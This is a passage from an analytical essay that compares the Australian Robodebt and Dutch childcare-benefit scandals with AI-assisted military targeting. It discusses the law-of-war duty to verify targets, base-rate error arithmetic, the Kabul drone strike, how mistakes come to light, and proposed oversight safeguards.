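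Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. This duty is needed because Article 50 applies only when the attacker has doubts. Without it, an officer could glance at a name, feel no doubt and approve the strike. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

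More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. The ICRC concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the duty to verify binds all states anyway. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a 2006 ruling on the targeted killing of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. It required thoroughly verified information about the targeted person's identity and activity, and held that the attacking army bears a heavy burden of proof.

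When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander whose reviewers have 11 minutes for each nomination could argue that a longer check was not feasible. But the army decides how many nominations to generate, how many reviewers to employ and how soon to strike. If a shortage of reviewers excused a short check, the army could weaken its legal duty by generating more nominations. The Protocol does not expressly address this problem.

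### How much doubt is enough

Read literally, Article 50 would forbid attacking a person if there were any doubt about whether they were a civilian. Few armies could fight under that rule, because wartime intelligence is rarely certain. Britain therefore declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops.

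In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that soldiers may not attack someone if it is not reasonable, given the circumstances and the information they have, to believe that the person is a combatant. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC likewise accepted that soldiers cannot meet the standard of a criminal trial and asked for as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the situation. None of these tests sets a percentage for how certain soldiers must be.

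The US Defense Department used to reject the presumption of civilian status. The 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual* stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It still did not permit attacks on merely speculative grounds.

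In July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual so that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An officer who has no information either way must therefore hold fire. But the word "indicates" leaves open how strong the information must be, and an officer might regard a high score from a computer program as sufficient. The manual sets out the department's view of the law, and the department's general counsel can revise it without a vote in Congress.

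### How a cut-off score settles doubt

Suppose a program gives everyone a well-calibrated score from 1 to 100, so that 80 out of every 100 people with a score of 80 are fighters. An officer who sets the cut-off at 80 accepts a one-in-five chance that a person who just reaches it is a civilian. If the officer lowers the cut-off to 70 because the list is too short, the chance rises to three in ten.

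The officer may see this as a decision about workload. The people who later approve the strikes may see names but no scores, like the Dutch officials who handled high-risk applications, and may feel no doubt about any particular name. The army has thus decided how much doubt to tolerate without anyone having considered the question under Article 50.

In practice the scores may not be calibrated. A program that measures how closely people resemble known militants can give someone an 80 even if the chance that the person is a militant is not 80 per cent.

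An error rate for a whole list can also hide serious doubt about some of the people on it. A list of 1,000 people might include 100 civilians, which matches the 10 per cent error rate that officers reported for Lavender. The chance of being a civilian might be 2.5 per cent for 800 people on the list and 40 per cent for the other 200, which gives 20 mistakes in the first group and 80 in the second. Most officers would have substantial doubt about the people in the second group, even though the overall rate is correct. Carney's objection to averaged income applies here too, because an average for the whole does not establish the facts about one part.

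One defence of cut-offs is that human analysts also make mistakes, and any standard below certainty accepts some wrong strikes. A number at least makes the accepted risk explicit, so lawyers and commanders can argue about it. That advantage disappears if nobody has measured the error rate at the chosen cut-off, or if an officer who needs more targets can change it without a commander's approval.

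### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most people it flags

The error rate also depends on the base rate, here the share of adults who are fighters. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and a system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 9,000 fighters and wrongly flag 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians.

More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the system classifies 98.9 per cent of the population correctly. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of fighters the system finds and *w* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then

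share of flags that are right = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

With the figures above, the probability that a flag is correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48 per cent. A flag from this system would therefore not meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. To reduce wrong flags to 10 per cent of the list, the system could wrongly flag only 1,000 civilians, or about one in every 990 civilians.

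The share of wrong flags falls if other evidence first narrows the search. Among 100,000 people of whom 10,000 are fighters, the same system would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 900, so only 9 per cent of its flags would be wrong. An army that scores a whole population therefore needs a much more accurate program, or much better checks afterwards, than one that scores a group it already has reason to suspect.

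The next table compares two possible checks on the 18,900 people flagged in the first example. One removes every woman from the list, assuming all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women. The other uses separate evidence that confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and clears 90 per cent of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Civilians as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
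| Flagged by the system | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| After removing women | 9,000 | 4,950 | 35% |
| After the check against separate evidence | 8,100 | 990 | 11% |

The first check resembles the one that Israeli officers described for junior militants. It halves the number of mistakes but doesn't protect men who were wrongly flagged. The second is much better, although it wrongly clears 900 real fighters, which a commander will take seriously. It also works only if the evidence comes from a source other than the phone that caused the program's mistake.

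### Who makes the case for the person flagged

Few welfare recipients took their rebuttal as far as the tribunal. In the University of Sydney interview *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney estimates that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts, or about 400 of the 794,000 that Carney counts elsewhere. Many more people sent in payslips at an earlier stage, so the figure understates how often recipients contested their debts. Others, like Amato, did not know there was anything to rebut. Nextens reports that in the Dutch CAF 11 case, the tax authority did not tell parents which information it needed.

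A person on a target list does not have even this limited opportunity. Armies have a reason to keep such lists secret, because a fighter who knew he was on one would hide. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Such a warning lets people leave a building, but a man does not learn from it that the army thinks he is a militant, and it gives him no way to answer.

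The attacker's verification therefore has to take the place of the rebuttal that people could make in the welfare schemes. Besides confirming that the name on the file matches the name on the list, someone has to consider what the person would say if asked, for instance that his cousin has the same name or that he bought the phone last month, and then look for evidence of it. In Amato's case, such a search eliminated almost the entire debt once Centrelink asked her employer and bank, which it had the power to do all along. Her own declarations, already in Centrelink's records, were also evidence against the debt.

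This kind of search is harder in war. An employer's payroll can establish what someone earned, but no comparable record proves that a person is not a fighter, and real fighters try to look like civilians. The army also makes the accusation, searches for evidence that it is wrong and decides the case. Usually no outsider can object before the strike, so only the army's own reviewers can find an innocent explanation in time.

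## How wrong debts and wrong strikes come to light

When reviewers miss an innocent explanation, the organisation makes a mistake without knowing it. It may find out later from its lawyers, appeals, an outside inspector or the people it has harmed. Both welfare agencies received warnings from all four and carried on for years.

### The Australian legal advice of 2014

Australia's first warning came before the scheme existed. In October 2014 the Department of Human Services described its plan to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation. In November, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ.

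Social Services did not pass the document on, although government rules required it to, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. It still conveyed the substance in January 2015, when it told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. The paper that Scott Morrison signed on 20 February mentioned this, but a draft of the cabinet proposal six days later stated that no change was necessary.

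In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission explained why Social Services had dropped its objection. In February 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. The Commission found that this was serious corrupt conduct. The causes it listed included the compliance branch's ignorance of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary.

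Ministers were unlikely to notice the problem. The cabinet's budget committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. The Commission accepted that Morrison had relied on these summaries. The committee had the authority to reject Robodebt but little time to study the proposal, and the papers did not disclose the averaging. Its approval was therefore nominal, much like that of an official who sees only a flag.

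### Tribunal decisions that stayed private

A low number of appeals can be mistaken for success. When the department tested the scheme on 2,600 people in 2015, it noted that appeals were below the normal rate. Glenn (2017) reports in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that 45 people appealed, and that internal reviewers changed seven of the first eight decisions they finished reviewing. Most of the changes were small, and eight cases are too few to prove much, but they were a reason to check the debts that nobody had challenged.

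People who lost an internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. By 24 January 2017 the department had an internal brief on the tribunal's decisions. One decision held that the department could not raise a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings. The brief called another decision "more sensible". That decision accepted averaging where payroll records could not be obtained, but it also stated that the method did not comply with the legislation.

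On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, gave the first of his five rulings that averaging was unlawful. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from salary records. A department lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. The department accepted the result in that case but kept using averaging in other cases.

It could do this because the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. The next recipient did not know that an earlier one had won, and the next tribunal member might not know either. An appeal to the second tier would have made the reasoning public. A government lawyer had warned that one such appeal would make the question of legality public, and Social Services dropped it in 2018.

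According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal doubted a debt because it rested on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The department was losing on this point about four times out of five. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all debts, but it should have prompted someone to measure that rate. The two departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling.

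Carney lost his tribunal post that September, though the Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. His 2018 article helped prompt Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice, in August that year, was that averaging was not permitted. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

Even a court challenge could end without a ruling. In early 2019 a student, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to rule on the Robodebt scheme. Greggery, who was senior counsel assisting the Royal Commission, writes in *Justice for Robodebt* (2023) that the department then recalculated her debt at about A$700, reduced it to nothing, and disputed whether a ruling would still serve any purpose. The government conceded only in the second challenge, brought by Deanna Amato.

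### The Australian Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints against the Australian government. From November 2016 to March 2017 it received 331 complaints about the online scheme's debts, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The department had sent such debts to 126,571 people in 2016, or roughly 380 people for every complaint.

A woman whom Glenn's report calls Ms H had left an employer in November 2010 and told Centrelink so when she claimed benefits. The tax data showed her working there all year, and the system raised a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked the full year. The department then wrote that she didn't need to do anything more, but eight days later a debt collector demanded the whole sum. When she asked whether Centrelink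 could contact the employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility. The debt was eventually reduced to zero, but many people may have given up earlier in the process.

Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, published the report in April 2017. It criticised the letters, the website and the telephone service, and made eight recommendations. But it called the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That test is close to circular, because if an averaged figure counts as accurate until a better one arrives, the debt of anyone who never replies will always count as accurate. Ms H's debt arguably failed even this test, since Centrelink already had her statement that she had stopped work.

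The department told Glenn's office that it had never estimated how many debts were too high. In the report, Glenn also suggested the right remedy, which was to check a sizeable sample, including debts of people who had not answered the first letter. This suggestion was not among the eight formal recommendations, where Glenn asked more vaguely for an evaluation.

The report did not address whether averaging was lawful. Glenn's staff had doubts and drafted a passage on the question, but Glenn left it out because the office could not reach a clear conclusion. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". Jason McNamara, a senior department official, readily admitted trying to influence the report, and according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report*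 (2022), department officials "effectively co-wrote" it.

Social Services, meanwhile, was hiding its own legal advice. On 15 January 2017 a department official found the 2014 advice and emailed it to senior colleagues. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, met the Ombudsman's staff the next day. The Royal Commission found that she did not mention the advice. That same day a colleague telephoned Anne Pulford, the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice, and by Pulford's account conveyed that the department needed a legal justification for using averaging as a last resort. Pulford then wrote a second advice that contradicted the first.

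The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. She left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the first request and knowingly made misleading statements in the reply to the second. The Royal Commission had earlier identified one such statement, the claim that Human Services had changed its plan after Social Services objected.

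The deception only partly excuses the Ombudsman's office, because its staff already distrusted the department's legal argument and the office could have compelled documents or sought outside advice. Ministers and officials cited its report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised "significant progress" on the recommendations, seven months before the government gave up averaging.

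### Findings against individual Australian officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner's mishandling of a conflict of interest amounted to misconduct. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025.

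The six were Withnell, Wilson, Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert and Human Services' chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the last four of corrupt conduct, although the Royal Commission had made serious findings against each of them. The anti-corruption commission agreed that there had been serious maladministration but stressed that this is often not corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson, who had both retired, for prosecution, because their key admissions to the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

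The conduct inquiries that finished in 2024 had a lower threshold. The Australian Public Service Commission reports that reviewers considered 16 current and former officials and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The four who still worked for the government received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Some former agency heads disputed that the reviewers had any power over them, and those cases could not end until parliament clarified the law in August 2024.

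These findings came at least seven years after the main events, too late to help anyone with a false debt, though they could deter future officials. The government has since tightened the rules on legal advice in budget proposals and on dealings with the Ombudsman. Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than they tackle the structural causes of such failures.

### How the Dutch scandal came out

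The Dutch Benefits department received its clearest internal warning in March 2017. After the Council of State ruled for one of the CAF 11 parents, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the department, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly in the case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice and, by Palmen's account, kept her out of the matter afterwards. Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020, three and a half years later. (In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.)

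The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reached a similar conclusion from outside. His August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Not power play but fair play"), dealt with 232 families in CAF 11 and recommended compensation. Unlike the Australian report, it said plainly that the government had treated people unfairly. But it covered a single childminding agency, which made it easier for ministers to keep seeing the case as isolated. The government agreed to compensate these parents only in 2019, after the Donner committee had also recommended it.

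In between, pressure came from people with no official duty to audit the department. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept supplying evidence. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialists, repeatedly asked questions, and the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws published their findings. In December 2019, parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned that month.

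The government made this work harder. *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (DutchNews, 2020) reports that the first parliamentary inquiry found parliament had continually received late, incomplete and wrong information. Questions in parliament are a weak check if the department under suspicion answers them, but they worked here because the two MPs could compare the answers with the parents' letters.

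### What armed forces examine after a strike

Armed forces routinely assess their strikes, but mostly to find out whether the strikes worked. In American doctrine, battle damage assessment has three stages. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, for instance whether the missile hit the building and how much of the building collapsed. They then judge whether the target can still function, and finally how its loss affects the enemy's wider system, such as its supply network. The result helps a commander decide whether to attack again.

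These stages don't include checking whether the target was the right one. If software misidentifies a family home as a weapons store and a bomb destroys it, an analyst can correctly report that the target was completely destroyed. In 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of what it called a strike on a car bomb factory near Mosul. The building was the home of Basim Razzo, who survived. The attack killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

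Damage assessment can also miss deaths. An overhead camera does not show who was under a roof, and the drone may leave before neighbours dig out the bodies. If a gas cylinder explodes after the strike, the second explosion may be mistaken for stored weapons going off.

Civilian casualty assessment is a separate process that usually begins when someone reports that civilians have died. In the war against Islamic State, American assessors first checked each report against the log of strikes. If they found a matching strike, they reviewed the footage and other intelligence and decided whether the strike had more likely than not killed or injured civilians. They classed reports that met this standard as "credible".

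A true report can fail at each step. Survivors may not know where to send it, or may use a local place name that does not match the coordinates in the log. The log may be incomplete, and the footage may begin seconds before impact. The standard also reverses the presumption that applies before an attack, when doubt should protect a person. After an attack, the military does not count a dead person as a civilian casualty if the evidence is evenly balanced.

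In 2021 the *New York Times* journalist Azmat Khan published an analysis of more than 1,300 of these assessments. The military had found 216 of the reports credible. Its assessors had visited the site of a strike in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. By the military's count, mistaken identity played a part in only 4 per cent of the credible cases. At the sites Khan's team visited, it was a factor in 17 per cent of the incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. One would expect this pattern if assessors rely on the same video that misled the people who ordered the strike.

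### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul, a suicide bomber from the regional branch of Islamic State killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. US commanders expected another attack, and intelligence suggested it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, drone operators saw a white Corolla near a building they linked to the group. They followed it for about eight hours with up to six drones.

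The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid organisation. He drove colleagues around the city, and in the afternoon he loaded containers of water to take home. The people watching thought he was loading explosives. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a commander approved the strike. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children.

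People made this mistake, and there is no indication that an AI system nominated the car. They had live video from several angles and far more time than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described. But once they believed that the driver was a bomber, each ordinary errand seemed to confirm it. The original clue, a white Corolla, was weak because these cars are extremely common in Kabul and almost all their drivers would have been innocent.

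That day, the military said secondary explosions indicated that the car held a large amount of explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the *New York Times* published a reconstruction based on security camera footage from the aid organisation's office and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, admitted that the strike had been a tragic mistake and that the dead were unlikely to have had any connection with Islamic State.

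The Pentagon then asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, to review the case. Said reported in November that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. A child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, although he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the identification of the target before similar strikes. The Pentagon decided in December not to punish anyone.

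Said had played no part in the strike, but he was a serving officer and answered to the department whose conduct he was judging. The full investigation remained secret until the *New York Times* sued, obtained parts of it and published them in January 2023. They showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and that within three hours the military had assessed that at least three children were dead. For more than two weeks after that, it publicly maintained that it had hit a legitimate target.

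### The American offices for reducing civilian harm

The Kabul strike and Khan's reporting led the Pentagon to adopt an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022. The plan addressed confirmation bias and misidentification, placed specialists in the major commands, and required better data on casualties. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past strikes and share the lessons. Congress gave the center a basis in law.

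In March 2025 the press reported that Pete Hegseth's Pentagon was moving to close the center and the policy office that oversaw the work. The department cannot repeal the law by itself, but it can reassign staff and leave posts empty. Former staff say that few people were still doing this work when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. The military therefore lost much of its capacity to learn from mistaken strikes shortly before a campaign that hit 13,000 targets in a month.

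### Delay, independence and visibility

| | Early internal warning | Public admission | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | November 2019 | Recipients and their legal aid lawyers |
| Dutch CAF 11 case | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | 2019 | The parents' lawyer, MPs and journalists |
| Kabul strike | Analysts' reports within minutes | 19 days later | Journalists |

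In each case an insider knew of the problem long before the public did, and people outside the chain of command forced the admission. The Kabul strike came to light much faster than the welfare scandals, but its circumstances were unusual. It happened in a capital full of foreign reporters, the victim's American employer could vouch for him, and a camera had filmed him filling the water containers. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, six of them foreigners. The army published its findings and dismissed two officers within four days. Most families who lose someone in a strike have no such employer or foreign government to support them.

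A wronged welfare recipient can usually still complain, but a strike may kill the person who knew the innocent explanation and destroy the phone or papers that would have proved it. Relatives often cannot tell which country's aircraft dropped the bomb, let alone that a program had given the victim a high score.

Suppose that an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and 60 of them kill civilians whom it mistook for fighters. Survivors manage to report half of these, and assessors accept one report in six. The official record then contains 5 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 6 per cent. If the air force uses that record to judge its targeting software, it will underestimate the error rate by a factor of twelve. It could also retrain the software on the other 55 cases as if they were correct identifications, much as the Dutch department retrained its model on officials'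 past corrections.

To avoid this, someone has to investigate cases that nobody has complained about, as Glenn suggested for Robodebt. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed three areas of northern Iraq on the ground and examined 103 coalition air strikes, whether or not anyone had reported casualties. One in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Three areas cannot represent the whole war, and Khan and Gopal could go there only because Islamic State had been driven out.

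## Arguments over which lessons apply to military targeting

Few armed forces will send investigators to every place they bomb, so most wrong target nominations will never be found unless they are caught before the strike. People disagree about whether the welfare scandals are a good guide to the checks made before a strike. An article in Stuff (2024), a South African technology magazine, discusses the European Union's civilian rules on human oversight alongside British military policy, but writers on military AI seldom mention welfare agencies. Most of the links between their arguments and the two scandals are therefore inferences, not comparisons the writers make.

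### The argument that the causes are organisational

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) blame the failures of AI-assisted targeting mainly on governance. They argue that armed forces nominally keep a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability, geopolitical pressure and opaque systems undermine that person's oversight. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that there is less room to deliberate once people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

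None of these causes is specific to weapons, which is the best reason to think that the welfare lessons apply to military targeting. Someone who has to clear a queue can either examine one case properly or finish the next ten, whether approval leads to a debt or a bombing. Training doesn't remove that choice, and it didn't give Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer, the authority to stop debts she believed were false.

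The argument that pressure turns human approval into a formality is more useful for explaining past failures than for predicting new ones. Hospital staff and air traffic controllers also work under pressure with automated warnings, and most of them don't fail on the scale of Robodebt. Supporters of the argument would need to specify how much pressure makes approval a formality, and nobody has published such a measurement from a targeting cell.

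### The argument that armed forces are different

A welfare officer who approves a false debt is seldom held personally responsible, but a commander may be. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing a war crime and they did not do everything feasible to prevent it. A 2024 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, uses Lavender as its example and argues that a software recommendation creates no gap in legal responsibility.

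Targeting also has several layers of approval. Suppose three people review each nomination independently and each misses 30 per cent of the errors. Then 2.7 per cent of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. But if the mistake is in a file that all three rely on, the later reviewers may miss everything the first one missed, and up to 30 per cent get through. Dutch parents' cases also went through several layers of review, which failed because each relied on the others.

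Supporters of the software add that people cannot read everything the sensors collect, which *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* lists among the reasons armed forces want such tools. A program could also add a check, for instance by warning that a building on the list is now a clinic. Opinio Juris argues that the Israeli systems' lists might have been a useful start, like a specialised search engine, if the army had employed enough analysts to examine every entry. This is a good defence of the technology, but it depends on having enough staff to check every case, and the welfare agencies failed to meet that condition.

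### The argument for justifying or limiting the use itself

Ben Green, who studied human oversight in civilian government, argues that agencies should justify an algorithm before adopting it because individual sign-off is an unreliable safeguard. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a related position on war, calling for a moratorium until states ensure that systems contributing to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data, that their speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities, and that life-and-death decisions do not become automated in practice.

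The best argument for this position is that other people make the most important choices before anyone is asked to approve a strike. They set the cut-off score, the permitted civilian harm and the number of reviewers. A conscientious approver can reject a bad file but cannot see that someone lowered the cut-off last week. On this view, the army should have to prove, before using the system, that it is accurate enough at the chosen cut-off.

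Critics can reply that targeting without AI also kills the wrong people, as the Kabul strike did, so a ban might not make civilians safer. A moratorium whose conditions require human control also relies again on the safeguard that Green distrusts.

Limits on automation could stop short of a ban. Moynihan says Robodebt does not prove that all automation is bad, and gives the automatic renewal of American health cover as an example of useful automation. Mistakes in that system usually favour the person. By analogy, an army could let software remove names from a target list or put them on hold, but not add them. A mistake would then make the army miss a target without putting a new person in danger. The army could also let software search for rocket launchers but not score the people in a population.

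### Differences that cut both ways

One reason for longer checks in war than in welfare is that a wrong strike cannot be undone, whereas a government can refund money it wrongly collected. But holding fire can also do irreversible harm if a rocket crew escapes during the check and fires an hour later.

How these risks compare depends on how likely the target is to get away. Let *p* be the probability that a nomination is correct, *d* the share of wrong nominations that a longer check would catch, and *q* the chance that a genuine target escapes in the meantime. If a wrong strike and a lost target are equally bad, the longer check is worthwhile when

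(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *q*

If 90 per cent of nominations are correct and the check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the left side is 0.08, and the check is worthwhile as long as *q* is below about 9 per cent. If a wrong strike is three times as bad as a lost target, the limit rises to about 27 per cent. For a launcher that is about to fire, *q* would exceed either limit, while for a junior militant who sleeps at home every night it might be well below both. The law does not let a commander use this calculation to decide whether someone is a civilian, but it shows that the danger of delay can justify a quick check of some targets without justifying one for the whole list.

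Fighters also hide and deceive, so a reviewer has good reason to distrust signs that a man is innocent. The same behaviour makes the software less reliable, because developers train it on habits the enemy can change.

Secrecy in military targeting protects informants and methods, but it also shuts out lawyers, relatives and journalists, the kinds of people who exposed the welfare scandals. A military reviewer can cite the legal duty to verify targets as a reason to refuse approval, although a commander can argue that a longer check was not feasible.

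### Testing the four lessons

Quotas do harm when an organisation counts finished cases, doesn't count mistakes, and makes refusing slower than approving. Armies have one reason to avoid mistakes that the Australian department lacked, because a bomb dropped on a man who is not a fighter is wasted, while a false debt brought in money until someone overturned it. But this only restrains an army that finds out about its mistakes. If the Israeli officers' testimony about pressure is accurate, the conditions for harm existed in Gaza. It is unknown whether they existed in American units. An aim of 1,000 decisions an hour may only be an estimate of what a headquarters could do in an emergency, but it would become a quota if commanders expected staff to reach it every day.

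When nobody produced further evidence, the welfare agencies acted against the person. The law of war requires armies to do the opposite, but the lesson about the burden of proof could still apply to targeting, because the Australian department reversed that burden without changing the law. In practice, who bears the burden depends on what happens to a nomination that nobody has time to examine. The army bears it if the nomination lapses, and the person on the list bears it if the nomination goes forward.

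Wolf, a legal scholar, divides the use of these systems into three stages: legal qualification, in which the army decides what kinds of people it may attack; classification, in which it decides whether a particular person is one of them; and identification or location, in which it checks that it has found the right person. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. On that view, listening for a man's voice was far too narrow a check, because it covers only a small part of the last stage. Errors also accumulate across stages. If an army classifies 95 per cent of people correctly and then finds the right person 95 per cent of the time, it gets both right in only about 90 per cent of its strikes.

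Deference to flags counts as automation bias only if the reviewer has other evidence and still follows the machine. This lesson has the weakest support in targeting, because the experiments on military personnel found little or no special trust in machines. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional development, gives the risk more weight. It draws on Peter Layton, who argued in a piece for the think tank RUSI that software changes how its users think, steering them towards what can be measured, easier targets and action. The article calls the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza a cognitive failure. But if the Israeli army had accepted a known error rate, as some of its officers said, training them to resist automation bias would have changed little.

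Correcting errors requires that the people accused know of the accusation and can turn to a lawyer or a court. Even in the welfare cases, correction came very late. People targeted by an army usually don't have both that knowledge and that recourse, so the army cannot rely on the people it has harmed to reveal its mistakes.

### Safeguards and the objections to them

A cap on cases per reviewer would counter the effect of quotas. With a cap of 16 half-hour checks per shift, a headquarters would need 27 reviewers for 430 nominations a day. The strongest objection is that nominations peak when soldiers most need help, and a reviewer who has reached the cap could not check a seventeenth target, which may be the battery shelling them. An exemption for attacks in progress would partly answer this objection, but it would also give commanders a reason to call more targets urgent.

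One way to keep the burden of proof on the army is to show reviewers the evidence before the score and have them record their own judgement of it. The Cove's article suggests that a legal officer ask five questions before a strike, including whether the target is lawful on the verification the unit holds, "independent of the AI". *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated selection in Dutch public services, found that some agencies already hide the selection logic from officials so that they assess files without prejudice. But a reviewer still knows that a file is in the queue because something flagged it. If the only evidence is the phone data behind the score, showing the two separately achieves nothing. And if the score is accurate, ignoring it can make decisions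 worse.

One of the Dutch agencies also adds randomly chosen files, so that its staff regularly see people who have done nothing wrong. An army could hardly add ordinary residents' names to a queue that ends in air strikes, but it could insert invented cases with a known error. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The invented cases would measure the combined effect of deference and carelessness. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 false cases, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline.

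An invented case used to test reviewers could lead to a real strike if no one removed it in time, so the system would have to block it from going beyond review. Reviewers might still learn to recognise invented cases, and the test covers only mistakes its designers have thought of. It could show that reviewers notice wrong addresses without revealing that they never notice when someone has borrowed a phone.

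Someone also needs the power to halt the whole process, not just to refuse one target. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* promises "off" switches by design and an immediate pause for any system that stops meeting its requirements. In an army, the trigger for a pause could be a fall in the detection rate on test cases. Commanders will object that a halt in battle can lead to deaths, and that an enemy who learned of the trigger might try to set it off. But strikes could continue while the software is paused, because analysts could still nominate targets by other means.

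A halt also needs a condition for restarting. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that Australia would resume some of its harshest automated welfare penalties in late October 2026. The employment department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty IT and failures to apply social security policy. It cited IT changes and better training as reasons for resuming them. Welfare advocates said the government had not demonstrated how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

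People killed in a strike cannot complain, and outside audit is the closest substitute for their complaints. Defence Connect's *AI on the battlefield* recommends routine external audits for Australia, along with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. An auditor with security clearance could re-examine a random sample of approved targets and publish only the error rate, which weakens the objection that targeting must stay secret. A more serious objection is that a poor audit can protect a bad system, as happened when ministers cited the Australian Ombudsman's report for years to defend Robodebt. To avoid that, the auditor would need the power to take files directly, without having to clear the findings with the department.

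### How far the welfare reforms have come

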